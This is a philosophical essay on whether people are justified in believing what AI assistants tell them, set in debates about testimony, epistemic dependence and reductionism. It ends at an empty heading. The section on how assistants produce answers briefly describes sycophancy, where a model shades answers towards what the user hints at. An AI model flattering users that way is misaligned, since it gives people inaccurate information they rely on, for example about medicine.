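# Trusting an AI Assistant's Word: Testimony, Justification and Epistemic Autonomy

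## Believing what an AI assistant says

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions in ordinary language. People now use assistants to find out about almost anything, and often believe the answers without looking further. Two philosophical debates, both older than AI, bear on whether they should. One is about what entitles people to believe testimony, meaning what others tell them. The other is about how much people can depend on others and still have epistemic autonomy, which roughly means governing their own beliefs and inquiries.

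Suppose a woman who takes a prescription medicine every day catches a cold and wants to add a remedy from the pharmacy shelf. She asks an AI assistant whether she can take the two together. It says yes, with a sentence of explanation, and she believes it and takes both. She does not read the leaflet in the box, ring a pharmacist or open the link under the answer. She therefore skips verification, which means testing a claim independently of its source. Even if the answer is true, her belief raises a question, because she could have reached the same true belief by tossing a coin, and most people would think worse of her if she had.

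Her case is ordinary. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts weekly users of the company's products at 1.2 billion, and OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* lists practical guidance, information-seeking and writing as the leading uses of ChatGPT. Independent surveys cover fewer countries but have better questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. About half of adults used chatbots, a quarter used them daily, and about four in ten used them to search for information. About a fifth used them for medical advice, according to Search Engine Journal's account of the same survey. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another tenth were not sure whether they had. So many people receive AI answers without going to an assistant for them.

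Health questions are a large part of this traffic. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that in January 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million regular users, one in four of them asked about healthcare in a given week. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year, and that 19% had used it to understand or compare treatments. Among those who had asked about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, so roughly one US adult in eight asked and did not follow up. These figures only loosely measure how many people checked the AI's answer, since a later appointment may have been unrelated to it, and a person who never saw a doctor may still have read a medicine leaflet. In a second poll, from May, KFF (2026) found 29%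 of adults using AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

### Testimony, justification and trust

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, "testimony" covers any case of one person telling another something, inside or outside a courtroom, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains. Testimony is a statement that someone offers to others as true, and that a hearer may believe because the speaker said it. Sometimes a hearer believes a statement for another reason. If a caller says she has lost her voice, the listener may believe her because she sounds hoarse, and would have believed it just as firmly if she had been reading out a shopping list, so her word adds little.

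An assistant's answer may not be testimony in this sense. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions as humans do. Without intentions, an assistant may not be offering anything as true. But the woman's situation is enough like a hearer's for the other terms to apply.

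A belief is justified if it is reasonable to hold, whether or not it is true. On the standard analysis, a person knows something only if she believes it, has good reasons for it, and it is true. A patient who believes a careful pharmacist who has misread a label has a justified belief that is false. If she instead decides by flipping a coin and happens to be right, her belief is true but she has no justification for it. Most of the debate about relying on others concerns justification, because a patient deciding whether to swallow the tablets can't directly see whether what she was told is true. She can only weigh the reasons for and against believing it.

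Further information can also remove or weaken the justification for a belief. Such information is called a defeater. The woman might open the box and find a printed warning against the combination, which is a reason to think the answer false. Or she might learn that the assistant had confused her medicine with another of a similar name, which would take away her grounds for thinking the combination safe without showing that it is dangerous. Defeaters can themselves be defeated, as when a pharmacist explains that the printed warning applies only to a much higher dose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, both main theories of testimony require that the hearer have no undefeated defeater. Under reductionism she also needs independent reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, while under non-reductionism she may believe the speaker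 by default.

Reliance and trust are different, though everyday speech runs them together. Reliance is believing or acting on a source's output, whatever one's attitude towards the source. Trust, in the sense that interests philosophers, adds the expectation that the other person will take one's dependence seriously and be honest and careful because of it. A man who oversleeps because his alarm clock's battery died is disappointed in the clock, but if a friend had promised to wake him and could not be bothered, he might fairly feel betrayed. It is also possible to rely on people without trusting them, as when a detective acts on a paid informer's tip.

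The woman clearly relies on the assistant, but it is less clear whether she also trusts it, and surveys do not settle the question. KFF found that 69% of those who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it at least "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. But that question measures how accurate people expect the output to be, and people can expect accuracy from a thermometer too. Marchal and colleagues argue that a trustworthy source needs both competence and virtues such as honesty and conscientiousness. They hold that an AI system can meet the second requirement by reliably behaving as an honest source would, regardless of its internal states. That may be enough to make reliance sensible, but it is harder to see how it could make betrayal possible, unless the company behind the product does the betraying.

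### Dependence before AI

The woman would have been in much the same position if she had rung a pharmacist. She could not have tested the reply herself and might not have followed the pharmacology behind it. Hardwig (1985) examined this predicament in *Epistemic Dependence*, which writers on AI still draw on. He began by listing things he believed without possessing the evidence, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence, much of it is open only to people with long training, and life is too short.

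Hardwig argued that a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons for believing a claim can still believe it rationally, provided they have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. They might, for instance, have grounds for thinking that the expert carried out the inquiry the claim requires. On Hardwig's view, this is enough even if the layperson has not done that inquiry, is not competent to do it, and cannot judge the merits of the expert's evidence or perhaps even understand it.

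Hardwig's main argument for this is that denying it leads to what he called a paradox. In any complex culture, more is known that bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. If rational belief required having the evidence oneself, people would become less rational as their culture came to know more. A determined critic could accept this and conclude that most people's beliefs are less rational than they suppose. To answer that critic, Hardwig turned to science, where nobody wants to say that the results fall short of knowledge. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported an experiment on short-lived particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not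 have known how a given number in their own article was produced, and because all 99 were experimentalists, none could have done the theoretical revision that the results might require. Hardwig argued that if anyone knows what the paper reports, then either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it, and he left readers to choose between the two.

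Hardwig's claim that B's reasons are not evidence for p is open to doubt. He held that the case for p is no stronger after B learns that A has evidence than it was before. That seems right about the total evidence in the world, but wrong about the evidence available to B, since learning that a competent pharmacist approves a drug combination surely ought to raise B's confidence that it is safe. Hardwig anticipated the dispute in a footnote and fell back on a weaker claim, that B's reasons depend logically on A's. The rest of his argument needs only the weaker claim. A chain of people each taking another's word has to end with someone who has the evidence; otherwise their belief has no basis.

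He also concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because someone who tried to be intellectually independent in everything would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs. A layperson may look into an expert's credentials, but generally by asking other experts, which only lengthens the chain of dependence. She may refuse to defer if she has reason to suspect bias or bad faith. She should suspend belief, if she can, where the best experts disagree, but otherwise she should usually defer.

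People depended on others for knowledge before AI, so the woman's inability to check the answer herself is not in itself an objection to her believing it. Marchal and colleagues also start from this point in Hardwig and ask what would justify extending this dependence to AI systems. The difficulty is that Hardwig's A is a person who has reasons. A pharmacist's answer comes from the researchers who studied the drugs, through a chain of people, most of them trained and many of them accountable for mistakes. An assistant's answer also draws on those researchers, who wrote some of the text from which the system learned, but they are connected to the woman in a different way.

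### How an assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant is built around a large language model. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numerical settings until it predicts well how a passage will continue. In the process, the model stores a great deal of information about the world, which users can draw out by asking questions. It composes an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. If the training text contained many consistent statements about a pair of medicines, the likely continuation will usually be true. If the text was thin or contradictory, the model can still write just as fluently, but it sometimes produces a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. Developers have improved factual accuracy, but Marchal and colleagues report that hallucinations persist. A false yes might therefore read to the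 woman exactly like a true one, whereas she could at least listen for hesitation in a human adviser.

Further training shapes how the model responds to people. In one common method, human raters compare answers to the same question, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer that raters prefer. Much of what makes an assistant useful comes from this stage, but raters can reward only what looks good to them, and people tend to like agreement. One result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. If the woman had written that she was fairly sure the two medicines were fine together and just wanted to confirm it, her wording could have pushed the answer towards yes. Developers also use other signals, such as whether a program can confirm that an answer is correct, but a user cannot tell from an answer which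 influence prevailed.

Many assistants also search the web before answering. The retrieved text goes into the model's input, and the answer draws on it, often with links. This helps with recent information and gives the user sources to check. The user still relies on the model to condense what the search returned, and Marchal and colleagues describe the way current models weigh conflicting sources as largely opaque. Attackers can also plant misleading material where a search will find it. Asking the assistant to explain its answer is no substitute for opening the link, because the explanation comes from the same system and may be a plausible account of a conclusion the model would have reached anyway.

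None of this shows that the woman was wrong to believe the answer, since a strange process can still be accurate, and human advisers also forget things and tell people what they want to hear. But it does mean that the usual signs of a good informant, such as a confident manner or a ready explanation, may be less reliable here than with a person.

### Two questions about the user

What, if anything, justifies her belief that she can take both medicines? She may need her own reasons to think the assistant is accurate on such matters, and it is unclear how many users have them. Or she may need none, as long as nothing she knows counts against the answer. A third possibility is that her own reasons hardly matter, and justification depends on how often the process that produced the answer yields truths. Philosophers developed these positions mostly with human speakers in mind, and they can lead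 to different conclusions about whether her belief is justified.

Even a complete answer would not settle whether a person who relies on an assistant in this way still governs her own beliefs. If the assistant is right about medicines more often than any pharmacist, and she has excellent grounds for thinking so, each belief she takes from it may be well justified. Over some years, though, she might lose the ability to notice a bad answer, or stop wondering about anything the assistant does not bring up. Conversely, a man who refuses all advice and works out drug interactions from an old chemistry textbook governs his own beliefs, but by Hardwig's reasoning he would do better to ask someone.

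## Whether an AI answer is testimony, an instrument reading or something else

Most everyday beliefs have an obvious source. A man believes it is raining because he looked out of the window, and he believes his train is late because the guard told him. The philosopher Shun Iizuka points out that beliefs taken from conversational AI are different, because philosophers disagree about how to classify them. The classification could matter for the woman with the cold. She may be able to rely on whatever entitles people to believe one another if the assistant's answer is testimony, but if it is more like a thermometer reading, she presumably needs some reason to think the device works.

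### Three kinds of belief

*Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of belief. A testimony-based belief rests on what another speaker has said. An instrument-based belief rests on a device's reading, as when a nurse looks at a thermometer and believes that a patient has a fever. Freiman thinks neither kind fits beliefs acquired from AI assistants and adds a third, technology-based belief, in which the source is not human but the content is in ordinary language.

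Philosophers have several explanations of how an instrument's read-out can justify a belief. For Lehrer, the user must accept that the instrument is trustworthy and be able to answer objections to relying on it. Sosa thinks that support builds up as the instrument keeps giving true results. In Millar's example of a fuel gauge, the amount of fuel causes the needle's position, and a driver who can recognise what the needle indicates can know how much fuel is left. Freiman objects that these philosophers assess the device and the user's senses but neglect the content of what a speaking device says.

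The objection is not very convincing for simple devices. Freiman classes a display that reads "50 degrees" as an instrument, and a recorded voice naming the next subway stop as a technology that speaks. Yet giving a thermometer a voice hardly changes its owner's reasons for believing it. Freiman's case is stronger for assistants. A thermometer measures one quantity, so someone who has compared it with a few others has tested nearly everything it does. An assistant answers questions about almost anything, and a good record on capital cities is poor evidence that it is right about drug interactions. Anyone judging its answer has to consider what the answer is about, much as they would with a doctor.

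Freiman rejects the testimony category because most accounts reserve it for people. On those accounts, a testifier intends to testify, can be judged as a responsible agent, and is something one could trust in the full sense. Green argued in 2006 and 2008 that machines can testify, because a belief from a machine can have the same content and epistemic status as a belief from a person, draw on the same abilities in the hearer, and feel the same to the hearer. Freiman replies that treating machines and people alike here would credit machines with intentions and responsibility, contrary to the accepted view in the field, but this shows only that Green's position is unorthodox. A better reply is that Green assumes the two beliefs can have the same epistemic status, which is the point in dispute. They could feel the same to the person who holds them and still differ in how well supported they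 are.

Freiman also rejects treating an answer as group testimony from all the people whose writing went into the training data, partly because those people did not intend to testify through the system, and partly because this view would draw attention away from the engineers and companies responsible for the product. The point about intention seems right in the woman's case, since a pharmacologist who once wrote a paper about her medicine did not tell her that the combination was safe.

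### Freiman's conditions for "AI-testimony"

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) sets out when an output counts as "AI-testimony", a concept meant to be used alongside human testimony without replacing it.

The output must state a proposition (something true or false) or allow a hearer to infer one. An assistant's sentences easily qualify. So does a siren, since drivers infer from it that there is an emergency.

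An AI must also generate the content, and an algorithm must deliver it, with no other human directly involved. This rules out a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads, because a person composed the words in advance. It also rules out a phone reading aloud a message from its owner's brother, because the message is the brother's testimony. Freiman does include Helen, a virtual assistant that used World Health Organization data to report how many COVID-19 vaccine doses had been administered. No human had thought of that sentence or decided to send it.

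Receiving the output must then feel similar to receiving testimony from a person, though the degree of similarity can vary. A typed chat resembles texting with someone, and talking with a humanoid robot would resemble a face-to-face conversation.

Finally, the proposition must be true, because Freiman's formal definition concerns how a person gains knowledge through AI-testimony.

Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because it doesn't require the system to be reliable or the user to have any reason to believe it. If a model made up an answer about two medicines and the answer happened to be true, the woman would meet all the conditions for knowledge even though she was right only by luck. The conditions work better as a description of a kind of source, with another theory explaining what justifies the user's belief. Freiman may intend roughly this, since the paper presents the concept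 as a complement to existing theories and traces responsibility for outputs to people and institutions.

The requirement that no human be directly involved may also exclude too much. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, imagines a student who has several language models write essays on the Soviet collapse, then picks one essay and hands it in. Her professor realises that a model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Because the student selected the essay, it might not count as AI-testimony, even though the professor is in much the same position as anyone reading an AI answer.

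### Arguments that an assistant cannot testify

The simplest argument against counting an AI answer as testimony is that testifying requires an intention to communicate, and assistants have no intentions. Elizabeth Fricker also denies that machines testify. Her 2023 Oxford talk, *Real and Fake Testimony*, treats one person telling another something face to face as the standard case. Letters, broadcasts and anonymous web pages depart from it to varying degrees but still originate with a human. On her view, Siri, ChatGPT and satellite navigation voices give only "fake testimony". She had used the same phrase in a 2015 paper for automated announcements of train times, but allowed there that a passenger who discovers that the announcement is automated does not lose her basis for believing it. So a belief based on fake testimony can still be reasonable.

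Both premises of the argument from intention can be questioned. People learn from private diaries, such as Sylvia Plath's, that were not written for readers. In her 2008 book *Learning from Words*, Jennifer Lackey therefore counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey certain information, or if it is reasonable to take it as conveying that information. An assistant's answer seems to meet the second condition. But under this definition someone must still perform the act of communication, and as Freiman notes, Lackey holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons, with their desires, goals and motives.

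Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, question the premise that assistants have no intentions. They cite experiments in which researchers found internal states of language models that represent a task, such as naming a country's capital, and could start or interrupt the task by manipulating those states. Williams and Bayne suggest that the states may function partly as intentions do. But being set to name a capital falls short of intending to inform someone. On Paul Grice's classic account, a speaker wants the hearer to believe something partly because the hearer recognises that the speaker wants this. Toddlers probably do not meet that standard, and Williams and Bayne doubt that adults always do.

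In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) treat assertion as a social practice. To assert something, roughly to state it as true, an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and others must be able to sanction it. The outputs of a language model that has only learned to predict text lack this function, but those of a model tuned for correctness may have it. According to Williams and Bayne, being open to sanction involves three things: others keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of an assistant's record, and training on human ratings arguably makes a model sensitive to what people think of its answers. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a current chatbot, since it would probably have to be conscious, or care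 about something, to have interests.

They illustrate this with a thermometer that has a button for users to press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but it would be strange to say that the complaints punish it or that it asserts anything. Williams and Bayne reply that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today may only partly understand the practice she is joining, and a loss of credibility does her no serious harm, yet she is on her way to asserting things. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do it too. Unlike the thermometer, chatbots can defend a claim, explain it, withdraw it, and switch between stating and pretending.

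The thermometer example may show less than it seems to about what a hearer should believe. Sanctions matter to a hearer largely because they make speakers careful. The button partly serves the same purpose without hurting anyone, and a nurse would reasonably prefer a thermometer that had one. So an assistant's answers could be worth believing even if Butlin and Viebahn are right that assistants do not assert.

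Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw a stronger conclusion. They build on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means committing oneself to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Asserting a claim is an action for which the speaker is responsible.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert claims, and therefore cannot testify.
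4. So a machine's statement gives no reason for belief by itself.
5. Either a human being vouches for the statement, or it is worthless as evidence.

Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot be responsible because talk of remorse or punishment makes no sense for something without an expressive face and body. They stress that any other explanation of why machines cannot be responsible would support their argument equally well. A reader who thinks an AI system could one day be responsible for its actions will reject the argument at this step.

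The step from "cannot testify" to "gives no reason for belief" is weaker, though. Brandom discusses a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. On his view the parrot makes no claim, because it does not grasp that red things are coloured or that they are not green. But he accepts that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks, and they also allow that a person may watch a machine over time, conclude that it tracks something, and form beliefs on that basis. They add that the person is responsible for those beliefs. That may be so, but the person then has evidence, whether or not anyone has vouched for the machine. They still have no one to answer for the claim if it turns out to be false.

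Vouching is still worth having. For Sparrow and Flenady, someone with a record of sound judgement may be able to vouch for a system after observing that it is reliable, even if they can't explain its inner workings. The community can later withdraw its acceptance, as judges can revise earlier decisions. However, it is hard to say who vouches for a general-purpose assistant. A company that sells an assistant while warning users that it makes mistakes is not really vouching for a particular answer about cold remedies.

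All these arguments rely on an idea of assertion drawn from human speech. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), suggest going through the rules that philosophers have proposed for assertion, such as asserting only what is true or only what one knows, and asking whether a machine could follow each. They expect this to yield a more abstract concept of assertion that fits machines. Williams and Bayne object that someone would then have to show that the new concept is better than the old ones, which Cappelen and Dever do not attempt. Mallory (2023), by contrast, argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's outputs literally mean nothing, and that users engage in a kind of make-believe in which the outputs have meaning. Mallory still thinks that people can gain knowledge of the world through this make-believe.

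### Whether a source must know what it says

Another reason for doubt is that an assistant may not know anything. On a traditional view, testimony passes knowledge from speaker to hearer, so speakers can pass on only what they know. If an assistant has no beliefs, it has no knowledge, and on this view nobody could come to know anything by taking its word.

Lackey rejects the traditional view. She argues that people learn from each other's words rather than from each other's beliefs, so what matters is whether a speaker's statements are reliable. In her best-known case, a brain injury has left a woman called Bertha prone to lying about what she perceives. A surgeon cannot cure the lying, so he alters her brain to give her false beliefs that cancel out the lies. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and lies by reporting a deer. Her beliefs on these matters are nearly always false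 and her reports nearly always insincere, yet the reports are highly reliable. Lackey concludes that a hearer can come to know from Bertha's report that there is a deer on the path.

In another, more realistic case of hers, a creationist schoolteacher teaches her class that humans evolved from an earlier species, because she thinks she has a duty to teach what the best evidence supports. The children learn this from her although she does not believe it. A defender of the traditional view might answer that the children's knowledge comes from the biologists, who did believe it. That answer is harder to give in Bertha's case, because nobody believed there was a deer until she said so.

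An assistant, like Bertha, can be accurate without having true beliefs. It also draws, as the teacher does, on people who knew what they were writing about. But Bertha is consistently reliable, while an assistant's accuracy varies with the subject and even the wording of the question. Lackey's test therefore has to account for the kind of answer and how the user asked for it. The answer the woman received might pass if the model is reliable about common medicines and she asked neutrally, but it might fail if she had hinted at the answer she wanted.

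Bertha's listener also knows nothing of her history. If he learned that she always lies, he would have a defeater until he also learned about the surgery. Many users of AI assistants are somewhere between these two discoveries, because they have heard that assistants make things up but have only a vague idea of how often or about what.

Assistants may not lack beliefs altogether. Williams and Bayne cite work by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. Philosophers dispute how belief-like such states are. If Lackey is right, only the reliability of the statements matters, so the woman need not wait for philosophers to agree.

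Lackey would still not call the answer testimony, because she restricts testimony to persons. That restriction seems to fit a little awkwardly with the Bertha case. If a speaker's words can give knowledge even when she believes the opposite and means to deceive, it is not obvious why testimony should require a speaker with beliefs and motives.

### Treating an assistant as if it testified

Bell presumes that current AI systems are not literally testifiers, since they probably lack the necessary mental states, but doubts that much depends on the label. A new concept such as AI-testimony does not help anyone decide which system to believe. Bell proposes to treat the AI as if it were a human testifier, as scientists use a model of one thing to learn about another, and to apply conclusions about the human to the AI when three conditions hold. The human and the AI must have similar observable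 features. In the human, those features must cause or ground the property in question, such as deserving deference. There must also be no known difference that would prevent them from doing so in the AI.

Suppose the woman had asked two assistants and received conflicting answers. When human experts disagree, a layperson can look at their track records, signs of bias and what other experts think. Bell expects similar considerations to help with AI. One difference is that a third assistant's agreement may be weaker evidence than a third pharmacist's, because developers train different models on overlapping text, so the models may share mistakes.

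Bell's main illustration comes from Amber Ross, who in 2024 adapted Hardwig's account of deferring to experts to AI systems whose workings nobody can follow. At a minimum, Ross's version requires that neither people nor more transparent systems have done the task on the scale required, that transparent systems could not practically do it, and that nobody can explain the opaque system in the time available. Bell points out that a cruder version, requiring only that nobody had done the task, would wrongly let people defer even where checking would take trivial effort. The woman, who could have read the leaflet in a minute or two, is close to that situation.

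Some of the earlier disputes still apply to this method. Bell thinks that an expert's intentions make no difference to whether a layperson should defer. But some philosophers hold that a speaker's assurance is what justifies the hearer, and they would think the missing intention does matter. Bell also concedes that the model gives little direct help with how to build a system, such as what training it needs before its outputs justify belief.

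### Three hard cases

Suppose the assistant had searched the web and quoted a sentence approving the combination from the manufacturer's leaflet. If the quotation is exact, the manufacturer has testified, and the assistant is like the phone that reads out a brother's message. But the woman still depends on the assistant to have copied the sentence correctly and chosen the right one, since a warning might follow in the next line. Her belief rests partly on the manufacturer's testimony and partly on a machine's output about what the manufacturer wrote. In Sparrow and Flenady's terms, perhaps nobody stands behind the choice of sentence, even though the manufacturer stands behind the sentence itself. Lackey's test would have to cover the reliability of both the leaflet and the assistant's quoting. If the woman opened the link and read the page, she would have ordinary testimony, however the assistant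 is classified.

A shop's chatbot is harder to classify. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a coat after forty days, the chatbot says yes, and the shop is legally bound by that answer. The testimony gap is small because the shop is responsible for what the chatbot says. Some philosophers call this proxy assertion. Williams and Bayne trace the idea to Nickel, who gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. Butlin and Viebahn object that a proxy who reads from a script only relays someone else's words, while one who is free to interpret needs the same abilities as any other speaker. The chatbot does more than relay words, since it composes sentences that nobody at the shop has seen, but it may lack those abilities.

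The shop's liability supports the customer's belief in an unusual way, because the shop can make the answer true by taking the coat back. Paying damages can't make two medicines compatible, so for the woman a company's liability would be at best indirect evidence, since it would give the company a motive to keep its answers accurate.

A nurse hears a talking thermometer announce that a patient's temperature is thirty-nine degrees. On Butlin and Viebahn's view, the thermometer asserts nothing, and Lackey would deny that it testifies, because it is not a person. It might meet Freiman's conditions, since a train announcement meets them if an algorithm has put it together from separate pieces of information, and the thermometer fits a number into a spoken sentence. Bell's method would add little, because the nurse needs to know only whether the thermometer is accurate. On any of these views,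 she can reasonably believe it for the same reasons she would believe a silent thermometer.

### Which grounds of justification remain

If AI answers are not testimony, the woman loses the grounds for believing the answer that only testimony can supply. She cannot say that somebody gave her their word. She also cannot assume that any default right people have to believe one another extends to a machine, although a philosopher might argue for a similar right to believe machines.

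She may still have other grounds for believing the answer. She can infer that it is probably true from the assistant's track record, provided the record concerns questions like hers. She can rely on someone who vouches for the system, such as a hospital that has tested it on questions about medicines, and the hospital's word is testimony in the ordinary sense. She can also use the answer to find human sources and believe those instead. If a reliable process is enough to justify a belief, as reliabilists think, her belief may be justified whether the answer is testimony, an instrument reading or something else.

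Even if the assistant's answer is testimony, that wouldn't be enough to show that the user is justified in believing it. A reductionist about testimony would still ask what independent reason she had to think the assistant was accurate about medicines, and a nurse needs much the same kind of reason to believe a thermometer.

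## The demand for independent reasons

Reductionists think that a speaker's word never justifies a belief by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a hearer's belief is justified if and only if she meets two conditions. She must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. She must also have no undefeated defeater, which non-reductionists require too. The view is called "reductionism" because it reduces a hearer's justification to what she perceives, remembers and infers. The woman with the cold perceives the word "yes" on her screen, remembers how similar answers have turned out, and infers that this one is probably true.

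The thesis is less strict than it sounds, because "ultimately" allows a hearer to rely on one person's testimony when deciding whether to trust another's. A patient may believe a doctor because a friend recommended him, provided she has her own reasons to rely on the friend. Hardwig's chains of experts had to end with someone who had evidence for the claim. Reductionists also require that the hearer's reasons for relying on the chain lead back to her own experience.

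The main motive for the view is a worry about gullibility. Anyone can post advice about medicines on a website. If readers needed no reason to think the author reliable, they could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger as long as they knew nothing against the post.

### Hume and testimony in general

David Hume gave the classic statement of reductionism in 1748. He held that people believe witnesses and historians because they are used to finding that testimony matches reality, and that nobody could know this without experience. Global reductionism is the version of the view that requires the hearer to have evidence that testimony in general is reliable. If a guard told a passenger that his train was late, the passenger would reason that what people say is mostly true, so the train is probably late.

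Critics reply that nobody could gather the evidence. If the passenger checks the guard against the departures board, he is relying on whoever runs the board, and if he checks the board against a newspaper, he is relying on a journalist. These checks are circular because they assume that testimony is reliable, which is what they are supposed to establish. If he counts only what he has observed, he has very little to go on. C. A. J. Coady pointed out that many people have never seen a baby born, and that most have never examined the circulation of the blood or the geography of the world.

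Some reductionists have answered that testimony is likely to be true even where nobody has checked it, because making false statements damages people's reputations and most people want to avoid that. But people learn much of what they know about human nature from other people, so this answer faces the same dilemma.

Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, has a better answer, which is that people can confirm testimony indirectly. Suppose someone reports snow in Maine. A person further south need not travel to Maine, because she can look for snow on the roof of a train that has come from there. Let C be the hypothesis that testimony is generally credible, T the fact that someone made the report, and N the sight of snow on the roof. Writing P(N | T) for the probability of N given T, the probability calculus gives:

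P(C | N and T) / P(C | T) = P(N | C and T) / P(N | T)

If credible testimony would make snow on the roof more likely, the right-hand side is greater than one, so seeing the snow raises the probability that testimony is credible by the same factor.

Shogenji argues that the test is not circular, even though she knows where the train came from only because somebody told her. She can take it as given that people made these statements without assuming that they are true, because their truth is part of the hypothesis under test. If testimony is generally credible, she should expect snow on the roof, and otherwise she has little reason to. People also run similar tests without planning to, because they constantly form expectations that depend partly on what others have told them, and most of these expectations come true.

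This seems to me the right kind of answer to the scarcity objection, but it works unevenly.

People who are given false information about trains find out when they are left waiting on the platform, but they may never discover that what they were told about a distant galaxy or a rare side effect was false. Elizabeth Fricker objected to global reductionism on related grounds. People tend to be more reliable about their own taste in music than about politics, so a hearer gains little from knowing how reliable testimony is on average.

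Young children are another difficulty, because a three-year-old believes her parents but has hardly had time to check them. Shogenji answers that she gathers the evidence while learning to talk. To work out that "amer" is a word for bitter, a learner has to notice that people use it when they taste bitter things, and she would find no such pattern if they mostly spoke falsely. By the time she can understand testimony, she has therefore had experiences that support trusting it, though Shogenji does not suppose that she draws this inference herself. A critic may object that evidence she cannot use does not make her belief more reasonable.

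### Fricker and the particular speaker

Fricker's alternative is local reductionism. The hearer needs reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this subject and this occasion, but doesn't need to know how reliable people are in general. These reasons are often easy to find. Someone who has heard a friend announce several new pets over the years, and has met each one, has good grounds for believing the next announcement.

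The demand for independent reasons is harder to meet with strangers. A traveller in an unfamiliar city asks a passer-by the way to her hotel and believes his answer, which seems reasonable although she knows nothing about him. Tim Kenyon replies that she can still draw on the context. She might reason that he seems to live nearby and has nothing to gain by misleading her. Fricker replies that on some subjects a hearer may presume that a speaker is trustworthy, provided she recognises what kind of testimony it is and monitors him for signs that he is unreliable. Shogenji remarks that this is hard to distinguish from the view Fricker opposes. Fricker also requires positive reasons only of adults, not of children, who are still developing. This exception is a little awkward, because adults assess speakers partly with beliefs they picked up as children.

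Hearers who monitor speakers also have to be able to tell when a statement is false. Some philosophers cite psychological evidence that people are bad at this, and conclude that local reductionism would leave hearers with far less justification than they suppose. Others dispute the evidence.

The woman asking an assistant her first question is in some ways like the traveller, but she has less to go on. The traveller has spent her life among people and knows roughly when they can give directions. The woman has no comparable experience of assistants, and no face or voice to monitor. Shogenji's point about learning to talk does not help her much either, because she learned English from people whose words matched the world, and that is evidence about people. An assistant can use the same words fluently because developers trained it on human writing, so understanding its answer gives her little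 reason to think the answer is true.

A user can also confirm an assistant's reliability indirectly, through her own experience, as when its recipe produces a decent cake and its spreadsheet formula gives the right total. These successes are weaker evidence that its advice about medicines is reliable. People may take an unsuitable combination once and feel fine, so feeling fine the next morning would be little evidence that the combination was suitable.

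### The reasons a user could have

A user's own past checks seem to be the best candidate for an independent reason to trust an assistant, but whether they are independent depends on how she checked. If she followed its directions and found the street, she relied on her own eyes, but if she compared its answer about a medicine with the leaflet in the box, she relied on the manufacturer. The second check is still worth having, and a reductionist can accept it if the user has grounds for relying on leaflets, though few people have tested whether a leaflet is accurate.

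Benchmarks are standard sets of questions on which testers score AI models. A user who reads that a model got 90% on a medical benchmark is relying on the testers who reported the score, the experts who wrote the answer key, and often a journalist who repeated the figure. She also has to judge whether the questions resemble hers. Relying on all these people may still be worthwhile, because benchmarks cover far more questions than she could check herself.

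Users also learn about the maker's reputation mostly through testimony, from news reports, advertising and friends. That reputation may support an inference like the one about human nature, because a company whose product gives bad medical advice stands to lose customers. The company therefore has a reason to prevent mistakes that people notice, but people might never trace harm from a wrong answer about an uncommon pair of medicines to the assistant.

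Agreement between models is different, because the user can observe it herself by asking two assistants the same question. But she cannot tell from their answers whether they reached them independently. For that, she would need to know how their developers trained them, which she would have to learn from the developers or from someone who had studied the models.

Most of a user's reasons for trusting an AI assistant include other people's testimony. These reasons can still count, since she may have found over many years that doctors, newspapers or public agencies are reliable. But her justification for believing the assistant can be no better than her justification for believing those sources.

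### Magnus on judging a chatbot's claims

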